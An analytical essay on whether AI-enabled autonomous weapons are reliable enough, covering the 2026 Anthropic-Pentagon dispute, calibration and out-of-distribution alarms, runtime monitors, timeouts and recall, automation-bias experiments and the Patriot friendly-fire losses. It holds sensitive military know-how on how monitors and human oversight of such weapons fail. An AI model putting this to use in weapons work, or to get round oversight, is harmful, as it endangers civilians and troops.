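How much reliability is enough became a public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons. He also argued that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not exercise the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

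Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense", so the objection was not one of principle. In remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast, he said that the models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved technically. On 27 February, the day after Amodei's written statement, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) added that using current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians.

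The government's reply was mostly about who decides. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", but insisted on access "for all lawful purposes". He also said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

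In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September by two votes to one, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The majority held that the defense secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Morse argued on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

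Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms rule out uses such as battle management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His office is one of those that must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

None of this settles whether the models are reliable enough. Neither side publicly gave a failure rate, a task or a set of conditions. Anthropic's position is still easier to defend, because whoever wants to release a weapon needs evidence that it works, and a supplier can reasonably refuse if that evidence is missing. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Schneider that the company was probably right about the limits of language models in weapons, and added that the Pentagon was not planning to use them that way.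 In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) likewise noted no publicly known use of a leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

The government's lawyers may have strengthened Anthropic's technical case. Defending the Pentagon's measures in July, they called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If they are right, the Pentagon would also find it hard to predict how such a model would behave in a weapon.

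### Is it enough to make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Armed forces mostly lack the data needed to compare autonomous weapons fairly with soldiers or existing weapons. Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that the weapons need not be perfect, because soldiers make mistakes too, and that if a weapon makes fewer, more people will die if it isn't used. Horowitz similarly considers an autonomous weapon ready when it is "as good as or better than existing weapon systems". This reasoning is sound if the comparison is fair.

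To calculate an error rate for soldiers, researchers would need to know how often soldiers attacked a wrong target and how often they had the chance to. Armed forces investigate some wrong attacks, but they rarely if ever count the times when a soldier considered firing and held back. A rough rate can be calculated for the Patriot batteries in Iraq, which hit at least two friendly aircraft during a period with 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Even this rate is unreliable, because many of those aircraft never came near a battery, and it describes crews and software working together rather than soldiers alone.

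The soldiers and the weapon must also face equally difficult situations. Otherwise the comparison can come out backwards, as in this invented example:

| | Error rate in open country | Error rate in towns | Share of attacks in towns | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 2% | 10% | 50% | 6% |
| Weapon | 3% | 15% | 10% | 4.2% |

The weapon is worse in both places but looks better overall because commanders mostly use it where mistakes are less likely. Real comparisons could mislead in the same way, since commanders ought to use autonomous weapons in the easier settings.

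If soldiers erred in 1% of attacks and the weapon in 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could run that many by showing soldiers and software the same recorded sensor images and having each pick the targets. The experiment would be well worth doing, although it would not test soldiers who are afraid or exhausted, or software that an enemy is trying to fool.

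The overseer also needs to compare the weapon with the alternatives available that day, such as a crewed aircraft or a munition with a working link to an operator. An autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes than an exhausted rifleman may still make more than either of these.

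## Warning signs during a mission and the ability to stop it

Once a munition is in the air, the overseer needs some sign that it is still behaving as it did in tests, and a way to stop it if it isn't.

### Reliable, predictable and understandable

A weapon that did well in tests may still behave in ways people cannot foresee or explain, because reliability is only a success rate. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, separately requires that AI do what people expect (predictability) and that it do so for reasons they can follow (understandability).

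An image classifier that is right in 99% of trials is reliable at that task, but if nobody can say which pictures it will get wrong, its next mistake is unpredictable and probably hard to explain even afterwards. A munition with a bent fin that always lands 200 metres to the left is predictable and understandable but unreliable. The radar-hunting munition is easy to understand because it dives at any transmitter that matches its library, but its overseer can't predict which radar it will hit, since that depends on who is transmitting. The ICRC's *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes all autonomous systems as unpredictable to a degree for this reason, and notes that limits on task, area and time make the results more predictable.

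Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, point out that a weapon's predictability and understandability vary with the operator and the surroundings, so no universal scale can measure them. An engineer who compiled the target library may foresee a mistake that would surprise the crew. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly ties reliability to a given task and user.

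Holland Michel's study recommended developing standard metrics for predictability and understandability, according to the summary *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*. States have not agreed on any such metrics. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists unpredictable outcomes and "black box" systems among the main technical problems. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) discusses whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Three months after that article, the UN expert group dropped predictability from its report. For now, an overseer has to rely on more limited signs that software can compute while the weapon is operating.

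### Is a 90% score right 90% of the time?

Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score between zero and one to each object it detects. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes an image classifier whose scores were too close to zero and one.

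To measure calibration, testers sort detections into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share that was correct:

calibration error = sum, over all groups, of (share of detections × gap between average score and share correct)

If half of the detections score about 90% and 70% of them are right, the gap is 20 points. If the other half score about 60% and 55% of them are right, the gap is 5 points. The overall error is the average of the two gaps, 12.5 points.

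Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured this error for two systems that detect objects in city streets, one using cameras and the other lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The researchers also altered the data to imitate bad weather and sensor faults, and tried correcting the scores with a standard method fitted to ordinary data.

| Average calibration error, in points | Ordinary conditions | Bad weather and sensor faults |
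|---|---|---|
| Camera, raw scores | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| Camera, corrected scores | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Lidar, raw scores | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Lidar, corrected scores | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Correcting the scores greatly reduced the error, but the remaining error more than doubled when conditions got worse. The proposed method, which also adjusts the score according to how familiar an object looks, lowered the errors in bad conditions only slightly more, to 7.2 and 6.9 points.

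Even a well-calibrated score becomes wrong when the mix of objects changes. Suppose testers calibrated a munition's camera software on equal numbers of radar vehicles and civilian vehicles, so that a 90% score means odds of nine to one that the vehicle is a radar vehicle. The crowded area has 400 civilian vehicles and 10 radar vehicles, or 40 to one. If the vehicles look just as they did in the tests, the odds fall to nine to forty. A vehicle with a 90% score is a radar vehicle only about 18% of the time, but the display still shows 90%.

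The score also doesn't cover objects the software failed to detect. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of detectors and concludes that when conditions change, detectors get worse mainly by missing objects, and that recalibration can correct the scores while accuracy still falls. This matters most for a weapon that is supposed to hold fire when it detects people near the target, because if the software misses them, no low score appears on the screen.

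An overseer can't check calibration during a mission, because someone would have to identify dozens of the objects independently.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also add an alarm for inputs that don't resemble the data the software learned from. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested such an alarm for the US Navy and Air Force on radar images of vehicles. Before the neural network names a vehicle, it turns the image into 256 numbers. The alarm measures how far these are from the numbers for the nearest reference image, and goes off if the distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of the reference images would trigger the alarm.

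Researchers trained fifty networks on computer-generated radar images and examined four closely. The alarm correctly flagged every photograph of a small object and every image of random noise. It was less reliable on real radar images of the vehicles. The weakest of the four networks misidentified 417 of 1,345 images. The alarm flagged 406 images, 212 of which the network had identified correctly, and missed 223 of the network's errors. With the best network, the alarm still missed 76 of 172 errors.

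The researchers concluded that the alarm is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. It carried some information, since the weakest network was wrong on 48% of flagged images and 24% of unflagged images. That could justify making a weapon more cautious after an alarm, but the absence of an alarm gives the overseer little reason to assume that the identification is right.

The alarm would also miss a good decoy, because it detects unfamiliar things and an enemy builds a decoy to resemble a familiar target. A real enemy radar operating in a new mode might still trigger it.

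### Disagreement between models

Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several models and see how much their outputs differ. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried this with six copies of each detector, trained from different random starting points. The calibration error was slightly worse than for a single model, at 9.1 points against 8.6 for the cameras and 16.0 against 15.5 for the lidar. The combined detections were also less accurate. Part of the problem was merging six sets of boxes around objects that stood close together, so the method might do better with an isolated vehicle. But *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that the calibration of such groups of models also worsens when conditions change.

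Agreement between models can be misleading because models that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models mistakes 4% of buses for troop carriers. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about roughly six buses in 100,000. If the other two models shared half of each model's errors, all three would be wrong about at least 2,000 in 100,000, about 300 times as many.

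Sensors of different kinds are less likely to fail for the same reason than sensors of the same kind. A decoy may transmit like an air-defence radar but look like a box on a pole. A munition with a camera and a radio receiver could detect the mismatch by comparing the two readings, which a munition with only a receiver cannot do.

### Sensors, links and departures from the plan

Health checks are the simplest live indicators. Software can check that sensor readings fall within normal ranges, that messages arrive on time, and that the position from satellite signals agrees with the position from the munition's motion sensors. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) asked developers how they monitored their systems in operation. Of the 34 who answered, 29% monitored values and ranges, 21% monitored requirements, and 16% checked that commanded actions had the intended effect.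 Such checks can reveal that a camera has failed, but not that haze is obscuring a working camera's view.

Silence from a communications link is also easy to mistake for a sign that all is well. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a monitor that ignored missing reports gave false all-clears when communications failed. The paper's own system avoided this error by showing "unknown" instead.

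Software can also compare the weapon's course, height and timing with the plan. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this in simulated drives with faults such as skipping a required checkpoint. A monitor that checked only for driving dangers detected none of these faults, because a car can drive safely to the wrong place. A monitor that compared the current situation with the mission detected 41% of them. But only 44% of missions succeeded with it, the same share as with no monitor, perhaps because many warnings came too late to help. The framework's own monitor predicts where a command will lead and can reject it before the car acts on it, which improved the success rate.

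The timing of a warning therefore matters as much as its accuracy. *ReAP* (2026) tests failure monitors for robots and scores them on how soon they raise the first alarm, as well as how many failures they catch and how many false alarms they give. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for every check, the assumption behind it, the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible. For the munition, one such rule might be: "If the two position estimates differ by more than 200 metres for ten seconds, abandon the search immediately without asking anyone." The paper also recommends watching for gradual decline, such as repeated replanning or a task that takes longer and longer, even if no single event counts as a failure.

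### Feldman, Dant and Dreany's proposal

Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024), in *War Elephants*, propose combining many of these signs under a new kind of specialist, modelled on the handlers who once drove elephants in battle. Feldman and Dant work for the contractor ASRC Federal, and Dreany for the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. Their system would work in four steps:

1. AI operators, separate from the soldiers who direct the weapons, watch displays of each model's inner activity. These include the activity of each layer of the network and maps of the parts of an image that influenced it. A good model should look complex, neither too simple nor chaotic.
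2. Several models run at once. If one struggles, the operators switch to another, fall back on rule-based software, or turn the AI off.
3. A software stand-in trains alongside the operators by observing how they manage the weapon. If the link fails, it takes over from them.
4. A rule-based failsafe withdraws the weapon after a set time without human supervision, or when its behaviour becomes odd.

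The paper does not report testing any of this. Its sample displays come from language models and from a model of what people look at in a scene, not from weapons.

The displays are the least supported part. An operator can spot a mistake this way only if it leaves a visible trace in the network and the operator recognises that trace. Rainey and colleagues looked for a pattern in the inner layer of their networks that would show when the networks were failing, but had not found a dependable one. Some explanations of a black-box model come from a simpler model that imitates it. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, warns that such explanations are only approximations and cites scholars who say they provide "ersatz understanding".

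Experiments also suggest that explaining a model to people does not reliably help them catch its mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested visual explanations of image classifiers' decisions. The explanations led people to trust even wrong decisions, and did not help them enough to tell which decisions were right. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see its workings were worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

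The participants in these experiments were not trained specialists, so trained operators might do better. A trial would be fairly cheap. Researchers could replay recorded missions with known errors to trained operators, give only half of them the displays, and count the errors and false alarms in each group. Without such a trial, an overseer has no good reason to treat the display as a safeguard.

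Switching models would help if an enemy had learned to fool one of them, but each model needs its own tests and legal review. Testers would need about 300 trials without a failure to support a failure rate under 1% for one model, and about 3,000 to do so for each of ten models. Feldman and colleagues also suggest that in very special conditions operators might switch on models with "unrestricted targeting". If this meant no restrictions at all on targets, the weapon could not comply with the rule of distinction.

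The software stand-in would learn least about when to stop an attack, which is the decision that matters most. If operators stop one attack in 500, then 5,000 supervised attacks contain only ten examples of a stop. A stand-in that never stopped an attack would still match the operators' decisions 99.8% of the time. The operators may also have stopped some attacks because of radio reports, which the stand-in would not receive under jamming.

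The failsafe is the most convincing part of the proposal, because a timer is easy to test and does not depend on anyone interpreting a display. Withdrawing the weapon when it behaves oddly is harder, because that relies on the same imperfect alarms. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* had already argued that teams of people and machines alone would not be enough to prevent unintended harm. Spazian and colleagues add that redundant safeguards can create new risks by complicating a system.

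### Recall, timeouts and self-deactivation

Recall means ordering a weapon by radio to turn back or break off its attack. A timeout ends its mission after a set period. Self-deactivation means the weapon disarms or destroys itself, for example when the timeout expires.

An operator can recall a munition only if the communications link is working, someone has noticed a problem, and there is still time to act. If a munition begins its dive 1 km from the target at 100 metres a second, it hits after ten seconds. Sending the picture to the operator might take one second, noticing the mistake and deciding to stop might take five, and sending the order might take another one. That leaves three seconds for the munition to turn away, which may be too few even if the operator could have recalled it during the search.

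According to the ICRC (2019), standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars require either human supervision with the ability to intervene and switch the system off, or a fail-safe. A fail-safe is harder to design for a flying munition than for a factory robot, which can stop moving, because the munition has to come down somewhere. It could fly home, crash in a chosen field or explode in the air, but each option puts someone at risk if the planners have chosen the place badly.

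A timeout can run from the launch or from the last contact. If it runs from the last contact, the overseer's station regularly sends a "continue" signal, and the munition abandons its mission if it receives nothing for, say, three minutes, which is then the longest it can act without supervision. If the radar hunt needs longer, the munition could leave the jammed area every ten minutes to request permission to continue. From the middle of the box, at 50 metres a second, it would reach the near edge in under two minutes. These trips would reduce search time, but they would let the overseer pass on news of a ceasefire or of friendly troops in the area. They would not let the overseer stop a mistaken dive between two contacts.

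Jamming takes away the overseer's view and the means of recall near the things an enemy wants to protect. Both are most needed there because the munition may also meet decoys and false navigation signals. Common practice fits this situation poorly. In the developers' survey, the most frequent responses to a misbehaving system were to notify a human operator (30% of respondents) and to hand over control to one (20%), and neither is possible without a link. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore requires local protection to keep working when remote monitoring fails. Before launch, someone has to choose a response to every alarm that could go off inside the box and load it into the munition.

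They also have to decide how sensitive each alarm should be. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the trade-off for a monitor, which should make a system safer without intervening so often that the system is rarely available. Suppose that in 1,000 searches a munition would make ten wrong dives. An onboard check catches nine of them but also stops 10% of the other searches, or 99. The force abandons 108 searches to prevent nine wrong dives, so eleven out of twelve alarms are false. People might start to ignore such an alarm, but an automatic failsafe would stop the search every time. If abandoning a search only wastes a munition, this many false alarms is probably acceptable near a town. If aircraft are already on their way and depend on the radar being destroyed, the commander will be tempted to raise the alarm's threshold so that it stops fewer searches.

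### Which signs the overseer can read, and when

In the radar hunt, the overseer can check some warning signs only before launch and others until the munition enters the jammed area. If that area begins 30 km from the launch point, a munition flying at 50 metres a second reaches it in ten minutes.

| Sign | Before launch | On the flight out | Inside the jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the match score | In the test records | Too few known transmitters to check | No check possible |
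| How often the alarms miss errors or sound falsely | In the test records | Too few cases to check | No check possible |
| Health of the receiver and navigation | Self-test | Live readings | Only the munition has the readings |
| Match scores and unfamiliar-signal alarms | Rehearsal with recorded signals | Live, for transmitters it passes | Only the munition has the readings |
| Departure from the planned route | Nothing to compare yet | Live comparison | Only the munition has the readings |
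| Link | Radio check | Signal strength and delay | Known to be lost |

The overseer can therefore use calibration and the quality of the alarms as warning signs only before launch. The same is true of the failsafe's test record, which shows whether the timer stopped the munition in trials, what the munition did when the link failed, and whether it disarmed itself. These signs deserve the most attention because they indicate what will happen when nobody is watching. The overseer should also read the settings, including where the munition will come down if it finds no target.

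The overseer has a last chance to check that the munition is working during the flight out. Before the warhead is armed, friendly troops along the route could switch on a transmitter with a known signal to test whether the receiver detects it and the software identifies it correctly. A failure would be an excellent reason to turn the munition back, though passing the test once would provide almost no information about the error rate.

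A munition like the Harpy produces fewer warning signs than one with an image classifier, but they are easier for the overseer to interpret. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that failures of AI models in unfamiliar settings can be hard to detect because the models are partly opaque. Adding a camera would provide a second check on each target, but that check might not be reliable. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors on military footage. The best had an average precision of nearly 30%, on a scale where 100% means no misses and no false alarms. The software only had to label objects as people or vehicles, not distinguish a tank from a car, and all the models performed poorly on small objects seen from the air. The researchers concluded that training on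 military images is still essential.

The designers also have to choose what the munition does if it receives no signal at the edge of the box. If it continues unless recalled, an overseer who is distracted, or whose screen has frozen, releases it by default. If it turns back unless it receives a new order to proceed, the overseer has to look at the last readings and decide. Early jamming could then turn the munition back before anyone has given the order, and the force would lose a search, but there would be no unsupervised weapon in the box.

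## Whether the overseer is fit to decide

Even with good readings, the overseer of the radar hunt can decide badly by trusting the munition too much or too little. Trust is calibrated when a person relies on a system about as much as its performance in the current conditions justifies. Relying on it more than that is overtrust, and relying on it less is undertrust. Suppose the munition picks the right transmitter in 98% of searches over farmland, but only 70% where the enemy has set out decoys. An overseer equally willing to release it in both places has calibrated trust in at most one of them.

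Automation bias is a common form of overtrust in which people accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. It can lead an operator to act on a wrong output, or to do nothing because no alarm has gone off. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject sound output, and it can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

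### Trusting a record or trusting an aim

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish two kinds of trust that soldiers might place in a weapon. The first depends only on whether the weapon is predictable and reliable. A soldier can trust a rifle this way because it has fired properly many times and will probably do so again. The second depends on understanding what the trusted party values, believes and tends to do, which is how soldiers trust one another.

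Roff and Danks argue that a track record is not enough for a truly autonomous weapon. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, focus on machines that can respond to shifts in context and plan beyond an immediate goal. They expected such machines in the near future. Such a machine will change its behaviour as the situation changes, and war keeps producing untested situations. Soldiers would therefore need the deeper kind of trust, but the way armed forces buy weapons and train with them gives soldiers no chance to develop it.

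Trust based on a track record justifies releasing a weapon in conditions like those in the record, while trust based on an understanding of aims could justify releasing it in new conditions. For example, a soldier ordered to destroy radars who finds one on a hospital roof will probably hold back without being told to, because the soldier knows what the commander wants to avoid.

The argument does not apply to every autonomous weapon. The radar-hunting munition follows a fixed rule, so an overseer who knows the rule can foresee some of its behaviour in untested situations, such as its dive at a captured radar. To do this, the overseer needs to understand the munition's mechanism but not its aims, because it has none.

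The deeper trust is hard to justify for a weapon that makes its own plans. People infer a comrade's aims partly from behaviour, but also from a shared upbringing, training and fear of death. With software, they have mostly behaviour to go on. Even if the weapon follows a commander's priorities in a hundred exercises, that is still a track record, and it may not hold in the next one. An overseer who could justify ending supervision only by claiming to know the software's aims should keep the weapon supervised.

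### How easily people give way to a machine

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond when a machine contradicts them. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

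| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about killing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference. Online participants deferred to a humanlike robot in 68% of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed text in 65%. Participants' doubt about their own first answers mattered more. In the laboratory, those who deferred had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not.

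People who kept their answer after the robot agreed with them became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was random too. This could be a more serious problem for an overseer, because a false confirmation makes a further check seem unnecessary without changing any decision that an investigator could later examine.

"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for what these people did, because nobody told them whether their answers were right and they had little chance of discovering that the advice was worthless. A person who is right 72% of the time and a partner who is right 90% of the time would disagree in about four trials out of 12 if their errors were independent. The random robot disagreed in about six, a difference that few people would notice. The experiment shows that people readily assume a machine is competent when they have no evidence either way, but not that they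 would ignore good evidence of its failures.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion, right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of changing an answer after the AI's suggestion was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those with the most.

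Horowitz and Kahn think this curve arises because a little knowledge makes people overconfident. That is plausible, but changing an answer is not always a mistake. In the practice rounds people averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experts' end of the curve also rests on only 25 participants, those who answered both of the quiz questions about AI correctly.

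In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where careful checking could reveal the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI.

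The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of testing. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", but only 4.6% when it was still being tested. The civilians changed about the same share in both cases. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI hardly affected the cadets.

The experiment cannot establish that military training explains the gap between the cadets and the civilians. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for skill, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

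Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure, which would suggest widespread undertrust, is probably too high. With 236 cadets, about 524 easy trials should have included AI advice, and the researchers scored 516, so they seem to have counted trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

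### What a laboratory task leaves out

These experiments show that people often defer to a machine, and that some groups defer less than others under the same conditions. They can't show how often an overseer would defer in combat. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. Their participants had no experience with the robot, no colleagues to consult and nothing at stake.

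It isn't clear whether combat would make deference more or less common. People deferred more when they were unsure, and combat creates plenty of uncertainty. But an officer who expects an investigation may check more carefully, and the crew of the Vincennes reacted to stress by rejecting a correct output.

The machines in the experiments were also wrong far more often than any weapon an armed force would knowingly field. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An overseer may see a weapon perform correctly for months before it makes a mistake, and twelve trials with a random robot reveal little about how alert that overseer will be.

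In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military settings, nobody who had a robot adviser described following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. Their answers do not settle whether the robot influenced them, because people may defer to a machine without noticing or without wanting to admit it.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

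American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, which shows what can happen when trained crews trust a weapon in combat. Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen identified the Tornado as a radar-seeking missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, and received no reply. It had about a minute to decide, and it shot the Tornado down.

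The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The battery's crew had followed the rules of engagement, but the symbol was wrong because the software's definition of a radar-seeking missile was too broad. Engineers had based it on the many types in use around the world instead of the threat from Iraq, so it also fitted a descending aircraft that did not answer the query. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power with no warning to the airmen, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used.

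According to the inquiry, Patriot crews had learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised against generic threats, but not on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so the crew needed to know when the symbol was likely to be wrong.

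In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had declined.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at once, and one did. The missile flew towards a target that did not exist, switched on its seeker and hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

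Hawley (2017) describes this second loss in *Patriot Wars*. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human errors in both cases. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) were against these friendly aircraft. In another incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

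The inquiries agreed that crews had been too passive, but they suggested somewhat different remedies. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. Hawley doubts that a larger role is enough. He thinks people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within seconds, and that an inadequately trained crew leaves a weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. The F-18 case supports his view, because commanders had given people a larger role by then, but the officer either did not know or did not remember what "ready" would do.

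An Army board thought that officer had enough information to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. He has some interest in blaming the Army's training, since he had warned about it in a 1992 paper that the Army ignored. But the British inquiry independently listed training among the causes of the Tornado's loss. The Defense Science Board, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, also called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise".

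### Five seconds for each decision

Good training does not help an overseer who has no time to think. If one person watches 12 weapons and each raises one decision a minute, there are 12 decisions a minute and five seconds for each. More generally,

share of time occupied = weapons × decisions per weapon per minute × seconds per decision ÷ 60

If a proper check takes 20 seconds because the overseer has to compare a picture with a map, checking three weapons takes a full minute.

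Even five seconds is optimistic, since decisions do not arrive at even intervals. When they arrive at random and each takes the same time, the average wait before the overseer can start on one is

wait = share of time occupied × seconds per decision ÷ (2 × (1 − share of time occupied))

An overseer who makes 12 decisions a minute, at four seconds each, is busy 80% of the time, and each decision waits eight seconds on average. If each decision takes 4.5 seconds, the average wait rises to about 20 seconds. A munition that takes ten seconds to dive could hit its target before the overseer got to that decision.

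The same problem arises just before release. If 12 munitions reach the edge of the jammed area within a minute, the overseer has five seconds to read each one's last signals. Launching them a minute apart would give the overseer a minute for each, but the last would arrive 11 minutes after the first, perhaps too late to protect the aircraft. The operating limits should therefore include a maximum number of weapons per overseer.

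Quiet periods are also hard for overseers. The general who asked for Hawley's study described a Patriot crew's work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley argues that nobody can stay fully alert for that long when nothing happens, and that a long run without errors makes people check less.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, expect forces to assign more robots to each person while people cope with injury, isolation and exhaustion. They propose commanding machines more as officers command subordinates, by giving them an intent and boundaries instead of controlling each action. This would take less of the overseer's attention, but that style of command depends on shared understanding and mutual trust, much the same trust that Roff and Danks think soldiers have no way to develop.

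### Tired and frightened people

The people overseeing machines are fallible too, which might seem to favour leaving more to the machines. For example, in the mistaken attack in Afghanistan that Ramos describes, the platoon had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet under fire and had already taken casualties. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensors' data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

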